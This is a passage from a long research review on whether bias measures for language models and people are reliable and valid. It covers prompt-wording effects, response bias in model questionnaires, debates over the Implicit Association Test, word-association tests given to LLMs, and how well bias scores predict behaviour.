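Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured the effect of wording separately from ordinary variation between replies. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five questions with the same meaning. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording changed the answer. That figure includes answers that would have changed even if the question had not, and using five questions gives more chances for a change than using two or three. In a fairer comparison, 10.5% of answers changed across three different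 wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical requests. Wording matters, but more than half of this instability also appears when the wording stays the same.

Wording affected the overall scores more than that comparison suggests. Rates of agreement varied with the wording by 5 percentage points for the steadiest model and 14 for the least steady. The ranking of the models changed little under four of the five wordings. Didenko and colleagues had 20 models choose between two defensible courses of action and also found a fairly stable ranking, even when changes of topic, role or language moved scores by more than 20% of the scale. A claim that one model is more biased than another may therefore be safer than a claim about how biased either is.

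Rankings are less stable when the task changes. When Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of bias test, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. They also found that, with 200 responses per model, scores from a single wording differed by an average of 10.6 points from the mean over 360 wordings. Spreading the responses at random over all the wordings and statements reduced the error to 1.9 points.

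In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found even less agreement between tests. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five methods, five times each. The methods included forced choices and direct questions about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 12.4% reflected preferences that held across methods, and the other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, method and outcome. When all five methods were averaged, a model's ranking of the outcomes had a reliability of 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods.

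Hung's methods differ in more than wording, though. A forced choice and an exchange rate may measure different things. If so, their disagreement is partly a problem of validity. The main analysis also covers only five models, because three others gave too few usable answers.

The same problem can affect measurements of a model's internal numbers. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in a probe's score. Adding test items would have raised the score's reliability from 0.018 to 0.021 at most, but using enough different prompts around the items could have raised it to 0.54.

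Averaging over wordings also fails if they all share the same flaw. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put racial labels into template sentences and had models classify the sentiment. Many of the models mislabelled neutral or positive sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about White people than when they were about other groups. The researchers suspect this is because American writers usually mention race only when someone is not White, so a phrase like "a White cartoonist" is unusual. If they are right, the score partly reflects the sentence pattern, and adding more sentences of the same kind would make the score look more reliable without removing the error.

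### Questionnaires given to models

The most thorough reliability studies of models have used questionnaires, which ask about opinions directly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. They ran each test five times and also tried rephrasing the questions, reversing the order of the answers, and ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon.

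A comparison group of 150 people in the United States answered the rephrased questions. Most models changed their answers no more than people did, although the consistency of the two smallest Gemma models fell below the human range on the racism test in every run. The standard was lenient, because a model failed only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among the people. Changing the punctuation usually left at least three-quarters of answers the same.

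Reversing the options changed many more answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the racism questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% of the sexism questions. Reversal has little effect on people, so these models were probably responding partly to the position or number of an option.

Jung and colleagues also tested validity. As in people, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Two other expected relationships had correlations of 0.43 and −0.37. The researchers take these as evidence of convergent validity, but none of the three is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.48 with 17 models.

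They then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. Models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and White users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores had negative or only weak positive correlations with this behaviour. Models with low sexism scores tended to use more stereotyped language in the letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often described women as warm and generous. Each test was paired with only one task, and its scores might have agreed better with behaviour in a different task. Even so, a user could not safely rely on the questionnaire alone.

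Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how a questionnaire can look reliable without measuring the intended trait. Good personality tests include questions that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral:

trait = 3 + (answer to "worry" − answer to "cool") ÷ 2

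response bias = (answer to "worry" + answer to "cool") ÷ 2 − 3

An anxious person might answer 5 and 1, which gives a trait score of 5 and no response bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a response bias of 1, meaning it tends to pick high numbers whatever the question.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-question personality test to 56 models and compared the results with data from 20,993 people. People who agreed with the "worry" kind of question usually disagreed with the "cool" kind, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. The share of the variance that comes from response bias is:

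share = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For this trait, response bias explains 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits on the test, the ranges are 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Without the five models that gave the same number to every question, the formula still gives 78–87% for models.

The researchers then looked at 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, most of them about taking risks. Where nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, the models' internal consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists normally consider good. It fell to around zero or below when the items were balanced between the two directions, which shows that the models were consistent mainly in how they used the response scale.

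The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answers. If developers had trained every model to have the same personality, even a slight tendency to pick high numbers could explain most of the remaining differences. Commercial models had less response bias than open ones, but the sample included only ten commercial models, and many of the open ones were small.

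### What carries over to association tests

None of the studies of wording or questionnaires above gave a model an association test, so their results may not apply to one. The LLM Word Association Test also has some protection against the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. It uses equal numbers of words from two opposing categories, which work like questions worded in opposite directions. A model that writes "Ben" beside every word therefore scores zero, if the researcher divides by list length instead of using the printed formula.

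*Beyond BFI* (2025) reports that changing only the number of questions per prompt, or including the earlier conversation, shifted GPT models' scores on a personality questionnaire. It instead proposes a test in which the model sorts words under "comedy" or "tragedy". Word sorting avoids rating scales, but its scores may still depend on the instruction and the choice of words.

Bai and colleagues partly guarded against this by using rewordings and synonyms, and by repeating a smaller study a few months later. But their main significance test, which gives a t value of 76, treats all 33,600 replies as independent, although they came from only 21 stereotypes and eight models. Treating the 21 stereotypes as the units, and using their average scores for the main wording, gives a t value of about 4. That is still very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), so the results still support a general lean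 towards stereotypes, but much less strongly than a t value of 76 would suggest.

Later researchers have handled wording in different ways. Hirsch and colleagues picked one of three instructions at random for each prompt. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), which tested attitudes to a form of Dutch street slang, used three translations of the instruction, each in two layouts. Its researchers first checked that the models understood the slang words, then averaged each model's scores. Both approaches are better than using a single wording. But an average can hide large differences, since scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, so researchers should also report the score for each wording.

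*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that some word scores fell when reasoning was turned on, so researchers should report the reasoning setting as well as the model.

### Refusals and new versions

If researchers count refusals as zero, a wording that leads to more refusals will appear to show less bias. Dropping refusals can also make the model seem less biased than it is, if it refuses mainly when its answer would have been stereotyped. Researchers therefore need to analyse refusals separately, as Cohen and Kincaid did.

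In Hung's study, the rate of refusals and other unusable answers depended on the method. Direct questions about exchange rates produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a method that described outcomes in words of increasing strength. Claude was among the three models left out of the main analysis, so the reliability figures cover only the models that gave usable answers.

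New versions make a true retest difficult. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o score differently, as Kumar and colleagues found, the test may be unreliable or the models may really differ. To interpret the difference, researchers would need to know how much the scores of one fixed version vary with the wording. Companies also withdraw old versions, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the test on them. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

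### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would give every model every combination of stereotype, wording and word list several times. Twelve open models, ten stereotypes, 20 wordings, five word lists and five repetitions would take 60,000 prompts, less than twice the number Bai and colleagues used. The models should come from different families. Some wordings should avoid naming the group, for example by using dialect, so that the wordings do not all share one flaw. A test with no social content, such as one on flowers and insects, would show how reliable the method is when the association is uncontroversial.

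Researchers could then estimate how much of the variance comes from the model and how much from each part of the test. They would need one reliability figure for rankings and another for absolute scores, since a wording that raises every model's score equally changes the absolute scores but not the ranking. They should fix the settings in advance, and repeat the study on dated versions of commercial models while those versions are still available.

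If a handful of wordings were enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 on both figures, it would be reasonable to describe a word score as a property of the model. If most of the variance came from combinations of model and wording, as in Hung's study of preferences, the score would describe the model and the prompt together. A company testing its own product for bias would then have to run the test with the instructions its customers use.

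## Whether the tests measure hidden associations or a reading of the task

Suppose a White American is consistently much slower on the race IAT when Black faces share a key with pleasant words. She may have an unconscious dislike of Black people. She may automatically associate Black people with bad things, whether or not she is aware of it. Or she may know how her culture portrays Black people without sharing that view. Part of the delay may have nothing to do with race, because some people are slow to switch from one sorting rule to another.

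### What the IAT measures in people

The claim that the IAT reveals unconscious attitudes has lost most of its support. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) recalls that the test's developers once described it as a window into a part of the mind that questions cannot reach. They now say only that it measures the strength of associations between concepts. An editorial, *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, cites research in which people predicted their own IAT results on a wide range of topics far more accurately than outside observers could. People also have some control over their responses, since they can fake their results by slowing down, speeding up or making deliberate mistakes.

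The philosopher Edouard Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, pointed to persistent problems with the validity and reliability of indirect measures, and with their power to predict or explain behaviour. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022), in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical “anomalies”?*, defend the measures but agree with Machery that the mental representations behind the responses are not unconscious, and that nobody has shown that direct and indirect measures draw on two separate attitudes. In their view, these findings are a problem only for researchers who treat the IAT as a pure measure of a stable, unconscious trait. Like Payne and colleagues, they think a response depends partly on the situation. They cite studies in which scores were more stable over time when the test showed the same meaningful context alongside the people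 or objects being judged.

Schimmack's objection is that the IAT mostly measures what self-reports measure, only less well. His original critique, *The Implicit Association Test*, found little or no evidence of discriminant validity, meaning evidence that a test measures something different from existing tests. If the IAT and evaluative priming both measure an attitude that self-ratings miss, they should agree with each other better than they agree with self-ratings. Schimmack gives these correlations:

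| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

On race, politics and self-esteem, the IAT correlated more strongly with self-ratings than with priming. But priming is a noisy measure, which lowers its correlation with everything, so it is fairer to compare priming's correlations with the other two measures. On race, priming correlated more strongly with the IAT (0.24) than with self-ratings (0.15). The difference might come from a shared implicit attitude, or just from both tasks measuring response times. On politics the two correlations were almost the same, and on self-esteem priming correlated with neither measure.

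Schimmack also used statistical models to estimate how strongly the attitudes behind the measures would correlate without the noise. Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021), who collected the data, replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that other modeling choices, guided by theory, lead to different conclusions from the same data. Schimmack answered that his model is simpler and fits better, and that even in their model the explicit and implicit factors for politics correlate at 0.9.

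A study of more than 3,000 medical students gives a simpler way to check his claim on race. The students rated their feelings about racial groups on a "thermometer" and took the race IAT, in their first year and again about six years later. Over that time, the thermometer correlated with itself at 0.43 and the IAT with itself at 0.40. The correlation between one measure at the start and the other at the end was 0.18. If the retest correlations show how much of each score is stable, the correlation between the stable parts is:

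0.18 ÷ √(0.43 × 0.40) = 0.43

Much of what stays constant in a person's IAT score is not reflected in their thermometer rating. Schimmack attributes this remainder to the method, meaning something lasting about how the person performs on IATs. The editorial lists possible sources, such as how much switching between rules slows a person down and how much some categories stand out more than others. A defender of the IAT could instead call the remainder an implicit attitude. These two measures cannot distinguish between the explanations, so researchers would need a second indirect test that was equally stable but used a very different task.

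### The case for automatic associations

Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, argues that the IAT can be a poor measure of individuals and still provide good evidence of automatic associations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, psychologists in the 1970s began to distinguish automatic processing, which needs no attention and is hard to suppress, from controlled processing, which is voluntary and takes effort. The Stroop task is the standard demonstration of automatic processing. People must name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are much slower when the word "red" appears in green ink. Nearly everyone shows this effect, and it is weaker in people who read the language less well, as we would expect if automatic reading causes it. Yet measurements of one person's delay are unreliable and predict little.

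Sripada thinks the race IAT works the same way. White Americans as a group consistently slow down on the incongruent pairing, by about as much as people do on the Stroop task. If everyone in a society absorbs the same association to a similar degree, the effect will be large, but individuals will differ too little for a test to rank them. Schimmack's critique does not conflict with this, since it concerns differences between individuals.

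But it seems odd to call an association a personal attitude if everyone absorbs it from the same culture. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy* notes that for years people were told their score showed a preference for one group over another, when it may show familiarity with stereotypes, or a complicated mix of the two. Sripada's argument does not establish which of these the score reflects, because knowledge of a stereotype can come to mind as automatically as a dislike.

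Jan De Houwer proposes defining bias as behaviour, namely the effect that a cue to someone's social group has on a response. The bias is implicit if the effect occurs under automatic conditions, for example when the person does not intend it or has little time to think. Researchers often infer an implicit bias from a person's biased responses and then use it to explain the same responses, which is circular. De Houwer's definition avoids this by treating the cause of the effect, which could be an attitude, cultural knowledge or something else, as a separate question for research. Gawronski and colleagues take the same approach and treat an IAT response as behaviour to be explained.

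This definition suits language models because researchers can replace "Ben" with "Julia" and see whether the response changes, without deciding whether a model can have attitudes. The contrast between a personal attitude and cultural knowledge is also much weaker for a model trained on human writing, because both come from that writing. The remaining dispute is whether the association affects the model's responses generally or only when the task seems to call for it.

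### The objection that the prompt asks for stereotypes

The LLM Word Association Test gives the model no criterion for choosing between "Julia" and "Ben". The only information about them is their names, which differ most obviously in the sex they suggest. The words fall into two obvious groups, one about home and one about work. A respondent who assumes the task has a point will look for a rule that connects the names with the groups of words, and the stereotype is by far the best-known one.

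Someone who thinks women and men are equally suited to office work could give the same answers. Most people asked to write "pirate" or "nun" beside "parrot" would write "pirate", whatever they believed about real pirates' pets. Prompts also often forbid extra text, so a model cannot add that it sees no good basis for choosing.

Much of the evidence from models fits this objection. Larger models tended to have higher word scores, as we would expect if a high score depends on working out what the tester wants. Racial associations were strongest when the prompt used the words "black" and "white". One line about identity could reverse a model's preference for its own name. GPT-5 followed stereotyped and reversed rules almost equally well when the prompt stated them.

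Even if the objection is right, the model must have learned the stereotype to use it. But a word score would not show that the stereotype affects the model's decisions in tasks that supply some other basis for them. The objection is weak against matched-guise probing, where the prompt names no group.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica gives a different explanation for the gap between direct and indirect answers. On this account, alignment training changes a model's responses to prompts like those the developers used, but has little effect on its responses to unfamiliar prompts. The model gives a stereotyped answer to a word list because nobody trained it on word lists. Jessica adds that developers would not want to remove every such association, because many are accurate. For example, women probably do more yoga than men in Western countries.

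### When people took the models' test

The most direct way to check the objection is to give the word test to people, as Hedwig Oldenhof and colleagues did in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is a slang that arose in Dutch cities where speakers of many languages mixed, with words such as "doekoe" for money and "osso" for house. The researchers first gave 83 people an ordinary IAT, which paired slang and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Martijn. The average D score was 0.99, far above the old cut-off of 0.65 for a strong bias.

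Another 40 people then took the word test. For each of six slang words and their six standard equivalents, they picked one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. Each person completed four versions, two of which labelled the groups and the types of language. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests, people matched every word to the name stereotypically associated with it.

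A score of 0.84 means that about 92% of the words went to the expected name. If people had judged each word separately, with a 92% chance of the stereotyped choice each time, they would have produced a perfect sort of 12 words in 0.92¹², or 37%, of the tests. That is about 59 tests, well short of the 100 observed. The excess suggests that many people noticed the two kinds of words and applied one rule to the whole list. Oldenhof and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe the test, when people take it, as mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

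The evidence for deliberate sorting is circumstantial. People may differ in how strongly they make the association, which would also produce more perfect sorts than the calculation predicts. The researchers do not report how long people took or how they explained their choices. The topic may also matter, because Straattaal borrows many of its words from the languages of migrants. Writing "Mohamed" beside "doekoe" is therefore closer to stating a fact about the slang than writing "Julia" beside "wedding" is to stating a fact about women.

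The researchers gave seven models a longer version, with 75 slang words and their equivalents. They also asked people and models to rate each kind of Dutch on a 100-point scale from "without" to "with" a migration background. The last column shows how much higher the slang scored on that scale:

| Respondent | Word score | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 |
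| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | −18 |

The human rating comes from the 83 people who took the IAT. The models with the highest word scores also showed the association openly in their ratings, so here the word test did not uncover a hidden one.

Naming the categories in the prompt raised the models' word scores by an average of 0.36 but did not change people's scores, probably because people had already spotted the categories. This fits the idea that a model sorts more consistently once it recognises what the lists are about. But the models' sorts were more mixed than people's and varied from word to word, which does not look like one rule applied throughout. Scores fell slightly when the researchers counted only the slang words that a model could paraphrase correctly.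 Perhaps models gave some unknown words to Mohamed because they did not look Dutch.

### Comparing the correlations

Among people, the IAT and the ratings correlated at only 0.19, which could be due to chance. Among models, the word test and the ratings correlated at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the categories. When it did, the correlation was higher, but the paper reports it as both 0.67 and 0.73. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people may have partly separate automatic and deliberate processes, while a model may use the same learned associations in both tests.

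The human and model correlations are hard to compare, however. The human correlation is across individuals, nearly all of whom made the association. The model correlation is across seven models, each tested under three conditions: told to answer as a user of the slang, told to answer as a non-user, or given neither instruction. Telling the models to answer as a user lowered both the word scores and most of the ratings, which by itself would produce a positive correlation between the two.

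The range of models matters even more. Averaged over the three instructions, the seven models in the table have a rank correlation of 0.82. Their associations on the word test range from almost none for Qwen3-30B to nearly perfect for Claude. A model that knows little about Dutch slang will tend to score low on both tests. A comparable human sample would have to include people who had never heard of Straattaal, and its correlation would probably be well above 0.19. The people in this comparison also took a different test, a timed IAT. Among the 40 people who took the word test, scores did not correlate significantly with ratings, but so many scores were perfect that there was little variation.

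### Switching reasoning on

Another approach is to change something about the model or the conversation and see how the score changes. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones did this by switching reasoning on. If a word score reflects automatic associations, reasoning should weaken them, whether or not they concern social groups. If it reflects the model's reading of the task, the effect should depend on that reading. With reasoning on, the model might recognise a test of prejudice and avoid the stereotype, but it would have no such reason to change its answers when the words are harmless.

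Apsel and Jones used 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues, with 50 runs each:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, and for Llama, they added an instruction to think step by step.

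The second experiment used words that sound neutral but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. People "restore" peace or health, for example, but "cause" damage or illness. When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of words about equally pleasant, but in the word test they tended to put words like "restore" beside pleasant words and words like "cause" beside unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change the word-test scores in any model, though they rose slightly in the GPT and Claude models.

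These results count against Apsel and Jones's expectation that reasoning would weaken automatic associations in general. They fit the task-reading account reasonably well, but they also fit a version of the hidden-association account in which the association remains and the model suppresses it on sensitive topics. Apsel and Jones cannot tell whether reasoning steers the answer from the start or filters out a stereotyped first attempt, and they suggest that later studies examine the reasoning text. If that text regularly mentioned bias tests, as Claude's did in Lee and Lai's study, a low score would partly show that the model had recognised the test. Neither account explains why Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

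Among the stereotypes, reasoning lowered the scores most for race and guilt, and hardly at all for skin tone, where the labels are words like "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that these words have good and bad overtones in ordinary use, so a model may not take them to be about people.

### Making race explicit inside the model

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this possibility for the words "black" and "white". They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for instance, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Indirect prompts asked it to pair the words itself. The table shows the percentage of responses that linked black with the negative words:

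| Prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Pairing words marked as colours | not given | 93.6% |
| Pairing names such as DeShawn and Jake | not given | 38.5% |

In the pairing tasks, 50% means no preference. Alignment training made the model's pairings more stereotyped, but the stereotype slightly reversed when names made it clear that the task was about people. Adding an explicit reference to colour hardly changed the result, perhaps because the aligned model was already treating the words as colours.

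The researchers looked for this inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They took its internal representation of "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt and inserted it into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, the inserted representation shifted the answer towards colour by almost exactly as much as one from a prompt that mentioned colour. Representations of racial names shifted it towards race. The version without alignment training showed little preference for either answer.

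Sun and colleagues then tested the two explanations by making the model represent race more clearly. This should strengthen the stereotype if a racial association was influencing the pairings unchecked, and weaken it if the model had misread the task as one about colours. When they replaced the representations of "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early stages of the model's processing. In a second intervention, they trained the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial, which lowered the share to about 42%.

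The first intervention is the stronger evidence, because the training examples in the second also taught the model to write about unequal treatment, which may have reduced the stereotype on its own. Sun and colleagues believe that safety training takes effect only when the model represents the words as racial. If so, the model may still have a racial association that its safety training suppresses. But the results count against the simplest form of the hidden-association view, in which the aligned model's near-perfect scores directly express an association about race.

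GPT-4's near-perfect pairing of "black" with unpleasant words may also come partly from the colour, since English speakers use "black" in phrases like "black mood". People who sort photographs of faces in the IAT do not face this ambiguity. But the finding covers only Llama 3 and one ambiguous pair of words, so it does not explain the scores for gender. Recognising the category also does not always lower a score, since naming the groups raised it in the Dutch study. Developers have probably trained models to avoid stereotypes about Black Americans far more thoroughly than assumptions about who uses Dutch slang.

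### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the gender test with the names Sara and John, and it sorted all 14 words by stereotype. When he then asked, "Could you be wrong?", the model answered that the choice depended on criteria he had not specified, and that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. It offered to sort the words again on another basis, such as at random. Hills got similar results when he repeated this more than ten times, and when he tried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models.

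The model named the rule it had used and suggested others, as would be expected if it had been filling in a missing rule. If the association were hidden, the model might have been unable to explain why it sorted the words that way. But it could also have recognised the stereotype by reading its own list, which was already in the conversation. Its explanation is new text, not a record of how it chose the names. The question also encourages the model to find fault. Asking the same question after a random list or a correct arithmetic answer would be a useful control, because it would show how often the model still reports an error.

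Even a truthful explanation would not rule out an automatic process. People can predict their own IAT scores, so a person can describe an association and still produce it automatically.

### Why the association may matter either way

Supporters of the word test can accept much of this criticism, because De Houwer's definition places the bias in the response. If a manager gives a chatbot two employees' names and a list of jobs, and nothing else, it may assign the stereotypically female jobs to Julia. The manager gets the same assignments whether they came from a hidden association or from the model's inference that she wanted them. Ordinary requests often leave out the basis for a choice, so a habit of filling that gap with stereotypes could do harm whatever its cause. Sun and colleagues similarly count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, even if the model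 represents the words as colours.

This is a good reply to the objection that the scores are an artefact, but it also narrows the claim. A habit of following stereotypes when nothing else is available might disappear once the manager adds two CVs, whereas an association that operates regardless of the task should still have some effect. Clearer instructions would fix a misreading but might do little about a persistent association. And if reasoning lowers a score only because the model recognises the test, the association could still affect decisions that don't resemble a test. Apsel and Jones allow for this possibility.

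### Experiments that would separate the two readings

Small changes to the word test would make the two accounts predict different results:

| Change | If the association works regardless of the task | If the model is looking for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Show one word per prompt | The lean stays about the same | The lean shrinks, since there are no groups of words to notice |
| Use two invented groups | The words are scattered between them | The words still form two neat groups |
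| Ask for a random sort | Some lean remains | The lean disappears |
| State that Julia runs a company and Ben looks after their children | Some words still follow the stereotype | The words follow the stated facts |

With invented groups, the direction of the sort would be arbitrary, so the average score would be near zero even if every reply put all the home words with one group and all the work words with the other. Researchers should therefore average the absolute values of the scores. If they divide each score by the length of the list, sorting 14 words at random would give an average of about 0.21, while a model that always separated the home words from the work words would score 1. They would need many pairs of invented names, because a made-up word can still sound like a real one.

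Asking a model to sort words at random is informative mainly when the model fails to do so. Llama 3.1 70B still showed a large gap when Marcuzzi and colleagues asked it for random answers, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the instruction. But a model can avoid any gap by alternating between the names, whatever its associations. Stating facts about Julia and Ben avoids this problem, because the facts give the model a proper basis for each choice, and any word it assigns against them is an error.

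Researchers should also give all four versions to people and time each choice. If people are deliberately applying one rule, they should be slow on the first few words and quick on the rest, and near-perfect sorts should become less common when each person sees only one word.

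## Whether the scores predict what models do

For an employer who wants a model to treat job applicants fairly, the model's word score is useful if it predicts how the model will treat them. The employer may not care whether the score reflects a hidden association or a guess about the task. Psychologists have looked for a similar link between the IAT and people's behaviour since 2000, and still disagree about how strong it is.

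They usually report the link as a correlation, r. If test scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half for discrimination is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With no correlation the chance is 50%. With a correlation of 0.27 it is about 59%, and with 0.14 it is about 54%.

### Reviews of the human studies

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports with 14,900 participants and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or bodily responses. Self-reports had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but their correlations varied much more from topic to topic. On race, the IAT did better, at 0.236 compared with about 0.12 for self-reports. This was the strongest evidence for the IAT's main claimed advantage, that it works where people will not give honest answers.

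Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, went back over the studies of race and ethnicity, added newer ones and got lower figures. The IAT's average correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for self-reports. It varied with the kind of outcome:

| Outcome | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | 0.42 |
| Response times | 0.19 |
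| Behaviour towards another person, such as choosing a partner for a task | 0.14 |
| Judgements about people | 0.13 |
| Policy and voting preferences | 0.13 |
| Small spontaneous behaviours, such as posture | 0.07 |

The bottom row counts most against the theory behind the test. If the IAT captures automatic bias, it should best predict behaviour that people don't deliberately control, but its correlation with that behaviour is indistinguishable from zero. The two highest correlations come from few samples, and they are with brain activity and the speed of a key press, neither of which is discrimination in the ordinary sense.

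Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, replied that the gap came mostly from which correlations each team had counted. Oswald and colleagues had included 33 correlations between race IATs and the treatment of White people alone, which averaged −0.02. Greenwald and his co-authors had counted only correlations that theory or the original researchers predicted. When they applied this rule to the newer data set, the figure for race rose to 0.204, close to their original 0.236. The rule is reasonable for testing a theory, but it excludes some relevant cases. The race IAT measures a preference for White over Black people, so one might expect high scorers to treat White people better than low scorers do.

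Greenwald and his co-authors also argued that small effects can matter when they reach many people or affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose one group has a 52% chance of passing each of five promotion rounds and another has a 48% chance. About 3.8% of the first group and 2.5% of the second will pass all five, so the first group's success rate is about 50% higher. The arithmetic is right, but a correlation doesn't give those pass rates. It measures whether people with higher scores discriminate more than people with lower scores. If everyone discriminated to the same degree, the correlation would be zero however large the harm. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the societal significance of such effects was unknown, and that all the reviews showed the IAT to be a poor predictor.

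*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), the largest review, covered 217 reports and 36,071 participants. IATs and self-reports each made a small independent contribution to predicting behaviour, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11. But correlations with behaviour varied so much between studies that the researchers thought any single average would be misleading. They expected a new study's correlation to fall between −0.14 and 0.32.

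The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour varied widely with a study's methods. It averaged 0.37 in studies that set out to test the link, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed attributes, measured behaviour towards two groups instead of one, and chose a behaviour that corresponded closely to the test. In studies that did poorly on all these points, it averaged 0.02. These averages come from 13 and six samples respectively, and the contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers looked for features that went with high correlations and then measured the correlations in the same data.

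Kurdi and colleagues bluntly criticized the quality of research in the field. The median study had 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation smaller than 0.43. They also found that the IAT predicted deliberate and spontaneous behaviour equally well, which again does not support the idea that it is especially suited to predicting unguarded behaviour.

### An experiment designed by both sides

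Researchers on both sides of this dispute had outside interests that complicated it. Oswald, Mitchell and Tetlock consulted for a firm that provides services related to legal uses of social science, while Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collaboration, with a team that included Mitchell and Tetlock.

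In one study, 2,114 White Americans completed four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination, including one that involved trusting a partner with money. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates what a set of tests has in common, called a factor, and relates the factors to each other. This reduces the effect of noise in any one test. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the factor behind the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%.

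The 45% refers to variance in what the four behavioural tasks had in common, not variance in any one task. The tasks had weak reliability, so they cannot have had much in common. If the shared factor made up a fifth of the variance in one task, self-reports would explain 0.45 × 0.20, or 9%, of the variance in that task. The same reduction would apply to the 2.5%. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, gives the raw correlations of the race IAT with the four tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. The highest of these explains about 2% of the variance in its task.

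Axt and colleagues say that their results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. On the optimistic reading, indirect measures predicted discrimination in a large sample, and the effect held across many different analyses. There was also some evidence that the measures predicted discrimination better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to control attention and impulses) or less motivation to control prejudice. This fits the theory, which predicts that automatic associations have more influence on people who do less to check them.

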